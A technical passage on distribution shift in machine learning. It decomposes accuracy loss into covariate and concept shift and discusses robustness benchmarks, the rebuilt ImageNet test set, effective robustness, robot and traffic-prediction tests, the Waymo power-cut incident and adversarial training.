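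$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[r_P]}_{\text{2.4 points}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q - r_P]}_{\text{3.6 points}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]}_{\text{6.0 points}}.$$

The middle term is the loss from concept shift, measured on the same patients before and after. The outer terms are losses from covariate shift. The left term grows when familiar but difficult inputs become more common, and the right term grows when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training. Covariate shift therefore accounts for 8.4 of the 12 points and concept shift for 3.6. This split lies between the results of the two orders.

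The choice of $S$ is still a convention. Making it proportional to the smaller of $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ would give 2.0, 3.3 and 6.7 points. Cai and colleagues found that such choices rarely changed their conclusions. The practical advantage of the $S$ used here is that the weights come directly from the domain classifier. An old record's weight is the probability that it is new, and a new record's weight is the probability that it is old, so no weight can exceed 1.

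Cai and colleagues tested the method on US census data, with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. In each case they created the shift themselves, so they knew the cause:

| Training data and target | Familiar but hard inputs | Changed relation | Rare or new inputs | Repair | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, used in Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 | Add education as an input | 61% to 70% |
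| People up to 25, used on all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 | Train on new data from all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people up to 25, used on all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 | Reweight the old data | 69% to 80% |

The middle columns give the loss in percentage points. In the first case, the model's accuracy was 70% in West Virginia. Cai and colleagues had left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so people with identical inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. The method put most of the loss in the correct column, with a standard error of about one percentage point. Adding education to the inputs then restored the accuracy, which can cost much less than collecting enough Maryland data to train a new model.

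The last two rows show why the amount of overlap matters. Reweighting worked well when older people were scarce in the data, but it can't make up for their absence. The division between the two covariate terms is a less reliable guide to choosing a repair, and Cai and colleagues accept that it can be arbitrary. In the last row, the largest term is the one they associate with collecting new data, yet reweighting was enough.

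### Distances between distributions

Developers often lack new labels, so they measure how far the inputs have moved and treat a large distance as a warning. Three common distances have the same form. Each looks for the function $g$ whose average differs most between the two distributions,

$$\max_{g \in G}\; \big|\,\mathbb{E}_P[g(x)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[g(x)]\,\big|,$$

but they allow different sets of functions $G$. The patient example gives these values if younger patients are all 40 years old and older ones all 70:

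| Distance | Permitted functions | Value for the change of mix |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Any with values between 0 and 1 | 0.4 |
| Wasserstein | Any that change by at most 1 per year of age | 12 years |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | Smooth ones, set by a similarity function called a *kernel* | 0.56 with a Gaussian kernel 10 years wide, 0.12 with one 100 years wide |

Total variation is the share of patients who would have to change for the distributions to match. It doesn't measure how much they would have to change. If the older patients were 41 instead of 70, the distance would still be 0.4. This makes it nearly useless for images, because brightening every picture imperceptibly can produce the maximum distance of 1.

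The Wasserstein distance is the least average movement that turns one distribution into the other. Here, 40% of the patients move by 30 years, so the distance is 12 years. It depends on the unit of measurement, and estimates from samples are too large when there are many variables. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, drew two samples from the same bell-curve distribution, for which the true distance is zero, and got large estimates in high dimensions. The excess shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ samples and $d$ dimensions, so with 20 dimensions, halving it takes about a million times as much data.

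MMD is easier to estimate, but it depends heavily on the kernel, as the table shows. It can also miss a severe change in a small group because it averages over the whole population. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) simulated shifts that affected only a small subgroup. MMD detected a harmful change in the inputs in 46% of runs and a harmful change in the outcomes in 6%. A test that searched for the affected subgroup detected these changes in 94% and 56% of runs, respectively.

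None of the three distances measures how much a shift harms the model's performance. The 6-point loss from the new mix is the total variation, 0.4, times the 15-point difference in accuracy between the age groups. If the model had been equally accurate on both groups, the total variation would still be 0.4, but the loss would be zero. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* that a variable can shift a great deal without affecting a model that hardly uses it. A distance between inputs also does not detect concept shift, so the fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% on older patients would not change any figure in the table.

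An adversarial attack is the extreme case of a small distance between distributions with a large drop in accuracy. If an attacker moves every photograph by an $\ell_2$ length of 0.5, the Wasserstein distance between the clean and altered photographs is at most 0.5, but accuracy may fall to zero. A distance therefore helps predict accuracy only when combined with a measure of how sensitive the model is to small changes. *TRACE* (2026), a method for deciding whether a retrained model can safely replace an old one, combines the two and estimates sensitivity from the model's gradients.

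### The classical bound and its untestable term

Between 2006 and 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues worked out how much a model's error could rise under a shift. Let $H$ be the set of models that developers are choosing from, and let $d_H$ be the largest difference between $P$ and $Q$ in how often any two models in $H$ disagree. Then for every model $f$ in $H$,

$$R_Q(f) \;\le\; R(f) + d_H(P,Q) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{g \in H}\,\big[R(g) + R_Q(g)\big].$$

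The proof takes three steps. Let $g$ be the model with the lowest combined error on old and new data.

1. On new data, $f$ can be wrong only if $g$ is wrong or the two disagree, so $R_Q(f)$ is at most $R_Q(g)$ plus their rate of disagreement.
2. That rate is at most $d_H$ higher on new data than on old data.
3. On old data, they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most $R(f) + R(g)$.

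Adding these up gives the bound. Developers can measure $R(f)$ on old labelled data and estimate $d_H$ from unlabelled inputs. But $\lambda$ depends on the labels of the new data, and developers with enough of those labels could measure $R_Q(f)$ directly. Without them, they have to assume that some model in $H$ does well on both old and new data, which amounts to assuming little concept shift.

The bound can also be very loose. Suppose the patient model uses only the age group. Then $R(f)$ is 8%, $d_H$ is 40% and $\lambda$ is $8 + 20 = 28\%$. The bound on the error is therefore 76%, but the true error is 20%.

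The bound nevertheless inspired methods that try to reduce $d_H$ by learning features that look the same in old and new data. Cai and colleagues examined one of these, DANN, on satellite images, training on pictures from before 2013 and testing on those from 2016 onward. An ordinary network lost 7.4 points, almost all of it because its features were distributed differently in the new images. DANN reduced that part of the loss to 1.7 points, but another 5.3 points now came from a change in how labels relate to features, which unlabelled data can't reveal. The total loss was still 7.0 points.

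### Concept shift where there is nothing to compare

In 2019, Han Zhao and colleagues replaced $\lambda$ with an explicit measure of concept shift, the average difference between the old and new labelling rules. Chen and Xia show that this average has no definite value when the supports differ. For example, if the old data included no patients over 90, the old labelling rule could assign them any risk from 0 to 1 and still be consistent with the old distribution, so the average difference can take almost any value.

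Chen and Xia's replacement compares each new input with old inputs nearby. It first finds the cheapest way to move the old inputs onto the new ones:

$$S_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\gamma}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\mathrm{dist}(x,x')\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\gamma \,\|\, P \times Q\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a plan that pairs old inputs $x$ with new inputs $x'$. The first term is the Wasserstein cost. The second term, weighted by a small number $\beta$, favours plans that spread each input over several partners, and it makes the best plan, $\gamma^*$, unique. The concept shift $S_{\text{cpt}}$ is the average Wasserstein distance between the label distributions of the inputs paired by $\gamma^*$.

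Suppose half the original patients are 50 with a 10% risk of illness, and half are 70 with a 30% risk. Half the new patients are 50 with a 10% risk, and half are 90 with a 60% risk. Ignoring the $\beta$ term, the optimal plan pairs 50 with 50 and 70 with 90. The covariate shift is the average age difference across the pairs, $(0 + 20)/2 = 10$ years, and the concept shift is the average risk difference, $(0 + 0.30)/2 = 0.15$.

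The new measure always has a definite value, but a positive value no longer proves that $P(y \mid x)$ has changed, unless the paired inputs are almost identical. Even if risk had always risen with age along the same curve, the concept shift would still be 0.15, because the paired patients differ in age.

To estimate $S_{\text{cov}}$, Chen and Xia split each dataset in half. The distance between two halves of the same dataset should be zero, so any distance they measure is sampling error, which they subtract (after squaring) from the distance between old and new data. The estimate stayed accurate with 70 dimensions. For $S_{\text{cpt}}$, they compare the recorded labels of paired examples, which overstates the shift when labels are ambiguous. If 60% of people read a figure as a 7 and 40% read it as a 1, two people's labels for it will differ 48% of the time, even if nothing has changed. They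 prove that the irreducible error in the two datasets limits how large this overestimate can be.

A new bound uses both quantities to limit the average loss on new data, which is at most the average loss on the old data plus $L_x S_{\text{cov}} + L_y S_{\text{cpt}}$. The constants $L_x$ and $L_y$ limit how fast the loss can change with the input and the label. Thousands of entrants in a competition to predict the heat stability of enzymes had struggled with unfamiliar enzyme families. On this task, the estimated bound was just above the true error for most of 120 families, and by this estimate much of the loss came from concept shift. The bound was looser for photographs and drawings of objects, but it still rose and fell with the error.

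The estimate needs labelled examples from the new data, so it is useful for explaining a loss rather than predicting one. $L_x$ is also hard to calculate for large networks, so Chen and Xia apply the bound only to their last layer.

*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) trains two classifiers to tell old data from new, one using only the inputs and the other also using the labels. If the second does better, the labels must contain extra evidence of change. The method separated concept shift from covariate shift perfectly on three families of constructed tests. But it falsely reported concept shift in a case designed to fool it, where the inputs had only become more spread out. The inputs-only classifier was too simple to detect this change, while the labels happened to reveal it. A weak classifier can therefore make covariate shift look like concept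 shift.

### Which patients and which variables

Knowing the kind of shift may not be enough to repair a model. An average loss of 2 points could mean 2 points for everyone, or 20 points for a tenth of the patients and none for the rest. Singh and colleagues designed a test called SHIFT to find such groups. Developers set the smallest group and the smallest loss they care about. SHIFT uses part of the data to find a group for which the model seems to perform worse, and the rest to check whether the loss is real. It does this separately for covariate and concept shift. It then tests whether a change in a few variables could explain the loss.

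The researchers applied SHIFT to a model that predicts hospital readmissions, trained at an academic hospital and moved to one that serves poorer patients. Average accuracy fell by 6.1 points, but in a group containing 42% of the new patients, covariate shift was linked to a fall of 15.4 points. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as a likely cause of both kinds of shift. The two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss in any group. Retraining on the new data might have hidden the mistake.

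In a second case, a model of health insurance coverage lost 13.7 points when it was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. Using demographic variables to update it only for the affected group raised its AUROC from 69.2% to 74.8%, while retraining it on everyone raised it to 73.0%. The confidence intervals of the two updates overlap, so the advantage of the targeted update is uncertain. SHIFT lists a variable as a possible explanation if the data don't rule it out, so a small dataset may produce a long list.

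Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for the variables behind a concept shift by repairing the old model. Their method, SGShift, keeps the old prediction $h(x)$ and adds a correction $\delta \cdot x$, choosing $\delta$ to minimise

$$\text{loss on new data} + \lambda \sum_j |\delta_j|,$$

where $\lambda$ is now a penalty that pushes most of the corrections to exactly zero. The variables that keep a correction are the suspects. In simulations where a few variables had changed, the best version of SGShift picked them out with an average AUROC of 0.86 to 0.99, compared with 0.64 to 0.83 for earlier methods.

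On three real medical datasets, SGShift recovered 90% of the lost performance by correcting fewer than a third of the variables. Importance weighting for covariate shift recovered at most 15%, although Lyu and colleagues suspect that it often had too little data to work well. In a model of COVID-19 hospitalisation, the largest correction after Omicron arrived weakened the link with respiratory failure, which fits Omicron's reduced ability to infect lung cells. But a small correction can restore accuracy even when many things have changed, because one variable can stand in for several others.

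### Hidden causes

In the Maryland case, education was a hidden cause of the shift. The patient example could work the same way. Suppose the model is right about 90% of older patients who take few medicines and 60% of those who take many. Its accuracy on older patients is then 80% if a third of them take many medicines, and 70% if two thirds do. That drop is concept shift if the data include only age, but if they also include medicines, the entire 12-point loss is covariate shift.

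Reddy and colleagues argue that many shifts arise from a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded cause that affects both the inputs and the label. For example, a state's economic policy may influence both household income and who receives food stamps. When such a cause changes, $P(x)$, $P(y)$, $P(x \mid y)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ can all change together, and a method that assumes any one of them is fixed will be unreliable.

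To find out how common this is, they estimated all four changes on eight real datasets using *mutual information*, which measures how much each distribution depends on the place or group the data came from. All four estimates were above zero on every dataset, and the reported change in $P(y \mid x)$ was the largest, but the figures for $P(y \mid x)$ can't be right. The changes in $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ must add up to the same total as those in $P(y)$ and $P(x \mid y)$, because both pairs describe the same joint distribution. For food stamps, that implies a concept shift (the change in $P(y \mid x)$) of $0.030 + 0.126 - 0.108 = 0.048$. The reported value is 2.118, which is above the maximum possible for a yes-or-no label. The other estimates still suggest that several distributions changed at once, but separate causes could produce that pattern as easily as one hidden cause.

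The evidence for recording more variables is stronger. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the label rose with the input in every environment, but a model fitted to the pooled data learned that it fell. Adding a variable related to the hidden cause corrected the error. On six of the real datasets, a standard tree-based model was right 69.9% of the time in new environments when it used only the variables most likely to cause the outcome, and 77.0% when it used all the variables.

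## How much accuracy natural shifts cost

Researchers have to collect new data to measure how much a natural shift lowers accuracy. In the mildest case they have studied, they built a new test set to match an existing one as closely as possible, and image classifiers still lost roughly 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy.

### ImageNet, collected again

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the process that had produced the ImageNet validation photographs:

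1. They searched Flickr, the original source, for photographs uploaded at about the same time as the old ones.
2. They showed online workers grids of 48 candidates and asked them to select every picture that contained a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture. The grids also included some of the original test pictures.
3. They calculated each picture's *selection frequency*, the share of workers who selected it.
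4. They chose ten new pictures per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original pictures, and removed wrong labels by hand.

They then tested existing models on the resulting 10,000 pictures:

| Model | Accuracy on the original set | Accuracy on the new set | Rank, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1, 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4, 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21, 21 |
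| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43, 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64, 64 |

The ranking hardly changed. A straight line fits the results well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2.$$

A similar experiment with 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures gave drops of 3 to 15 points, again with the best models losing least.

### Why the scores fell

Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 pictures the sampling error is about 1 point at most. There is also evidence against overfitting to the test set, since each extra point of accuracy on the original set came with 1.11 extra points on the new one. Researchers had tuned their models on the same test pictures for almost a decade, but if this had made the models good at those pictures in particular, the newest models should have gained little on the new set. Recht and colleagues accept that this doesn't rule out a form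 of overfitting that affects every model about equally.

They think the new pictures were slightly harder. To test how much the selection of pictures matters, they built two more test sets from the same candidates, choosing pictures that more of the workers had selected:

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
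| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten most selected per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The pictures in all three sets came from Flickr and had correct labels, yet accuracy varied by 14 points, about as much as the difference between the best and worst convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

The original pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the matched set should have been no harder, yet accuracy still dropped. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) attributes part of the drop to measurement error in the frequencies that Recht and colleagues used to match the two sets. If 60% of all workers would select a picture, there is a 17% chance that at least eight out of ten will. A pool of raw search results contains many mediocre pictures, so some of those that score 80% do so by chance. The original pictures had already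 passed an earlier selection, so fewer of their high scores were due to chance. Matching the measured frequencies therefore produces a new set with lower true frequencies than the original.

A test set that is harder for models isn't necessarily harder for people. Recht and colleagues tested people on the CIFAR-10 images that models did worst on, and people did about equally well on those from the old and new test sets.

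A simple model of difficulty also explains why the ranking survived. Suppose that picture difficulty follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that a model with skill $s$ classifies a picture of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Its accuracy on the whole set is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

If the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$ falls by the same amount for every model. In the results above, it fell by 0.31 for AlexNet, 0.34 for ResNet-152 and 0.36 for PNASNet, which is close to constant. Recht and colleagues offer this account as an illustration and don't claim it is the true explanation.

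### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

Like the relative corruption error, the measure that Taori and colleagues use separates robustness from general accuracy. It compares each model with the score that its ordinary accuracy predicts. If $\beta$ is the line fitted to ordinary models, the *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \text{accuracy under shift} - \beta(\text{ordinary accuracy}).$$

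For example, a hypothetical model with 78% ordinary accuracy should score $1.11 \times 78 - 20.2 = 66.4\%$ on the new pictures, according to the line from the rebuilt ImageNet set. If it scores 69%, its effective robustness is 2.6 points, although it has lost 9 points to the shift.

Effective robustness can also reward a bad trade. Suppose that a special training method lowers the ordinary accuracy of a typical model from 78% to 70%, and its accuracy under shift from 66.4% to 60%. The line predicts 57.5% for a model with 70% ordinary accuracy, so the retrained model has an effective robustness of 2.5 points, but it is worse on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy under shift that the method caused, which is −6.4 points here. A useful method should improve both. (They fit their line on a logit scale, which stretches differences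 near 0 and 100%, so their predictions differ slightly from those of a straight line. Some papers from 2026 use the name "effective robustness" for a ratio, and their figures aren't comparable with these.)

The study tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, most of them synthetic, such as blur, noise and adversarial perturbations. The natural shifts included the rebuilt ImageNet set, household objects in unusual scenes, and video frames. Models with high effective robustness to synthetic changes seldom had high effective robustness to natural ones. Effective robustness on the rebuilt set had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks.

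Those figures are for averages over many corruptions, and some individual corruptions were more informative. Models that coped well with brightness changes or Gaussian blur also tended to do better on new photographs. Yet training on brightness changes or blur did little to make models robust to new photographs, so the correlation probably has another cause. Training on synthetically altered images did help on a test of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where one combination of alterations gave 11.2 points of effective robustness.

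### When accuracy stays on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same close relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy in satellite images, wildlife photographs and a task of estimating an object's pose. The relation held across different network designs, training set sizes and training times. A developer with no data from the new setting can therefore reasonably use the standard test to choose between models, though it doesn't predict how much accuracy the chosen model will lose.

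The relation was weaker for some synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for tissue images used to detect tumours. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong training labels can even make ordinary and shifted accuracy negatively correlated if the inputs also contain many *nuisance features*, details that are irrelevant to the label. A model can fit a wrong label by relying on such a detail, for example the grain that a particular scanner leaves in an image. This may do little harm while the hospital keeps the scanner, but a new scanner changes the grain and therefore the model's answers. The model with the best ordinary accuracy could then be the worst one for images from the new scanner.

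In Taori and colleagues' study, models got above the line mainly by training on larger and more varied data. The gains on new photographs were small. In the best case, a model trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on the rebuilt set, compared with a predicted loss of 8.6. On drawings and sculptures, extra data added as much as 29.1 points of effective robustness. Quantity alone was not enough, since another model trained on the same 300 million images fell slightly below the line. Models trained on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet were less accurate but stayed on the line.

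CLIP, a later OpenAI model trained on far broader data, captioned pictures from the web, does well on many standard shift tests without any training for them. This may be because the tests contain little that is new to it, as with ImageNet-C. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) measured how much the image types within standard tests differ and found them poorly separated. It concludes that the tests are too easy for large models, possibly because the models' training data included similar or identical pictures. Effective robustness is also harder to interpret for CLIP, because CLIP was not trained on ImageNet and so ImageNet itself is a new distribution for it.

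### Several shifts at once, or one that grows

Most tests change one thing at a time, but several things can change at once, as when a self-driving car enters a new city in unfamiliar weather. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) combined three kinds of change. In a collection of drawn shapes, for example, colour may reveal the shape in the training data but not in the test data, some sizes may be rare in the training data, and some backgrounds may be missing from it. The researchers tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data from eight datasets, training more than 100,000 models.

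Combined shifts usually reduced accuracy more than single ones. But when a hard shift was combined with easier ones, the hard one accounted for most of the drop. Altering training images in simple ways worked better overall than methods designed specifically for shifts. CLIP and similar models did well on simple datasets but much worse on complex real ones, which is further evidence that broad training data has not solved the problem.

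Jeon and colleagues found that a method that helped with one kind of shift generally helped with the others too. This seems to contradict Taori and colleagues, but the two studies compared different things. Jeon and colleagues created most of their shifts by resampling attributes within one dataset, whereas Taori and colleagues compared altered pixels with newly collected photographs. Taori and colleagues also measured effective robustness, which subtracts the benefit a method brings under every shift by making a model more accurate in general.

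Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, examined how quickly models fail as a shift grows. They used an image generator to make pictures of ImageNet objects, with adjustable controls for 14 changes in weather and artistic style, such as snow that builds up until it covers the object. They tested more than 40 classifiers at five severities. For each picture, they recorded a classifier's *failure point*, the lowest severity at which it gave a wrong answer.

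The ranking of the classifiers changed with the type and severity of the shift. Suppose that at five increasing levels of snow, one model is right 85, 80, 70, 50 and 25% of the time, and another 72, 70, 67, 64 and 60%. The second has the higher average, but a developer in a town with only light snow should choose the first. Either model could score higher in a test that used only one level of snow.

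A strong alteration may destroy the object in a generated picture, which makes the picture's label wrong. Dünkel and colleagues' automatic filter catches 88% of such failures and wrongly discards 12% of good pictures. If a tenth of the generated pictures were bad, about 1.5% of those left after filtering would still have the wrong label. That is small compared with a large loss of accuracy, but it matters when two models have similar accuracy.

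### Predicting traffic

A self-driving car has to predict where other road users will go. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction models on about 45,000 existing recordings of traffic scenes from Waymo, the robotaxi company. It held back unusual scenes from training: those with many irrelevant road users, high safety relevance or unusual road layouts.

Each model gets two scores, both based on ratios of errors, and higher is better for both. *Quality* divides the error of a naive predictor, which has no map and ignores other road users, by the model's error. *Stability* divides the model's error when trained and tested on a random split of the scenes by its error in the shifted experiment. Each score is the average, over five error measures, of the geometric mean of the ratios on familiar and shifted scenes.

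These results are from the test in which the researchers removed irrelevant road users from the held-back scenes to see whether the predictions changed. The error is the distance between the true end point and the nearest of six predicted end points.

| Model | Error, familiar scenes | Error, shifted scenes | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive predictor | 11.4 m | 12.8 m | 1.00 | 0.95 |
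| SceneTransformer | 4.4 m | 5.5 m | 1.85 | 0.92 |
| AutoBot | 2.6 m | 3.3 m | 2.46 | 0.82 |
| MTR | 3.2 m | 3.9 m | 2.51 | 0.99 |
| Wayformer | 2.4 m | 2.9 m | 3.10 | 0.92 |

Wayformer had the best quality and MTR was the most stable. The naive predictor was more stable than three of the four real models because it had little accuracy to lose, so stability alone is a poor measure of a model.

The difference in stability between MTR and Wayformer is less meaningful than it looks. Both models' distance error rose by 21% from familiar to shifted scenes. MTR scored higher partly because its error on familiar scenes was slightly lower than in the random-split experiment, while Wayformer's was slightly higher. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per experiment, so chance variation in training could account for some of these differences. One of the five measures counts predicted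 collisions, which fell by more than a third for both models under the shift, probably because there were fewer cars to hit. That raised both models' stability scores even though their predictions hadn't improved.

### Robots that repeat what they learned

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) measures how robot control models, called policies, handle changes to LIBERO, a simulated test of tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Many policies now succeed at almost all the original tasks, but some make the same grasping movement when the target object is gone, or follow nearly the same path when the instruction is meaningless.

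The new test has 22 static changes, made before the robot starts, and 20 runtime changes, made while it is moving. They include moved objects, blocked views, shifted cameras and reworded instructions. Human reviewers checked that every altered task was still possible. Static changes reduced the success rates of the 17 policies by 25.1 to 41.8 points and runtime changes by 16.7 to 32.5 points. Here are six of the policies:

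| Policy | Original tasks | Static changes | Runtime changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |

The top five models are within 1.4 points of each other on the original tasks but up to 15 points apart under static changes. The original tasks are now too easy to show which model will perform best when the tasks are altered. π0.5 beat FastWAM under both kinds of change despite a lower original score. The reviewers used π0.5 to check and correct the altered tasks, which may have favoured it slightly, but MolmoAct2 also overtook FastWAM.

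The timing of a change also affected success. LingBot-VA succeeded 6.3% of the time when the camera had moved before the start and 60.8% when it moved partway through. Changes to the container that was to receive the object had the opposite pattern, with 56.7% success when the change came before the start and 29.2% when it came during the task. A robot may need its usual view to begin a movement and may then have trouble redirecting it. These averages come from only eight tasks.

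### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Although nobody had attacked them, Waymo's driverless taxis began to stop in the streets, and some blocked traffic.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. A car may also ask a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits for the answer. According to Waymo's answers to the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), lights were out from about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At around 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM.

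Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of cases the car later drove on by itself. Heavy traffic and other drivers, rather than dark signals, caused some of these stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) also reported that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

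*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects of the delays. It lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended the service. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, much of it on hold.

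This was mainly covariate shift, because dark signals, normally rare, became common across a large area while the rule for handling them stayed the same. The best evidence is that the cars followed the rule thousands of times and had few problems in the early afternoon. If the correct response had changed, they should have had trouble from the start. At some intersections police directed traffic, and there a driver must obey the officer instead of the four-way rule. For a model whose only input was the lights, that would be concept shift, but the cars' cameras also capture the officer.

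The loss came less from wrong answers than from a shortage of people to confirm them. Suppose ten assistants each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. At 18 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 25, the queue grows by five a minute, so after 20 minutes 100 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach an assistant. The formula for risk under shift averages over single inputs, so it doesn't capture the delay that arises when many cars need help at once, even though each car may be as accurate as before. A commentator at Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent.

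It is not fully clear why the surge came at 5 PM. Traffic had become more chaotic, and night was falling, which may have lowered the confidence of the cars' perception systems. Waymo has not given the city the location and duration of each stop, so outsiders can't separate these causes. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city had documented at least four.

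Waymo's fixes are consistent with this diagnosis. The company now marks areas without power, which gives its cars a variable for the hidden cause of the shift, so that they can request help less often when traffic lights are out. A sudden rise in requests now triggers an alert.

Other Waymo failures had different causes. In April 2026, a car detected deep flood water on a 40 mph road and slowed down but drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. The car had recognised the unusual input but responded badly. In May, seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction near San Francisco. They failed to recognise the construction zone, prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

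Waymo updated the software on all its driverless cars by the end of June. On 17 November, California ordered the cars off its freeways after new encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The new encounters may have had a different cause, but the June update had not made the cars safe enough around construction zones for the state to keep allowing them on freeways.

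## Whether training against attacks helps with noise and shift

Adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial perturbations, trains a model on inputs that an attack has altered to fool the current version of the model. It sometimes also helps models cope with blur, fog and unfamiliar surroundings, but the result depends on the attack budget, the data and the kind of change, and under some conditions it makes a model worse.

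### The worst change or an average one

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss $L$ small on clean examples. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst version of each example:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

This is adversarial risk with a smooth loss in place of the error count. The inner maximum is a search for the worst change, and the outer minimum is the update of the model:

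1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. For each image, search within the budget for the change that raises the loss most, usually with several steps of PGD.
3. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images.
4. Repeat with the next batch, searching afresh, because the old changes may no longer fool the updated model.

Each search step needs another pass through the network, so training with a ten-step search takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

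*Gaussian augmentation* replaces the search with random noise $\eta$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x+\eta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Training on random noise adds almost no computation, and the noise doesn't depend on the model. The half-space formula suggests that training on noise and training against attacks should have similar effects, since moving a flat boundary away from an image makes the image both less likely to be misclassified under noise and harder to attack.

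### Better on average, worse in fog

Ford and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the corruption benchmark. For Gaussian augmentation, they drew a noise level for each training image between 0 and a maximum of 0.1. These are average accuracies over the five severities, except in the last row:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gaussian augmentation |
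|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Noise (three types) | 58.5% | 77.8% | 88.1% |
| Blur (five types) | 74.6% | 81.8% | 76.5% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Contrast, highest severity | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation each improved the overall average accuracy by almost 5 points. Adversarial training beat Gaussian augmentation on every type of blur, but most of its gain over ordinary training on blurred images came from frosted glass, where accuracy rose from 51.1% to 80.2%. Its average gain on the other four types of blur was less than 2 points.

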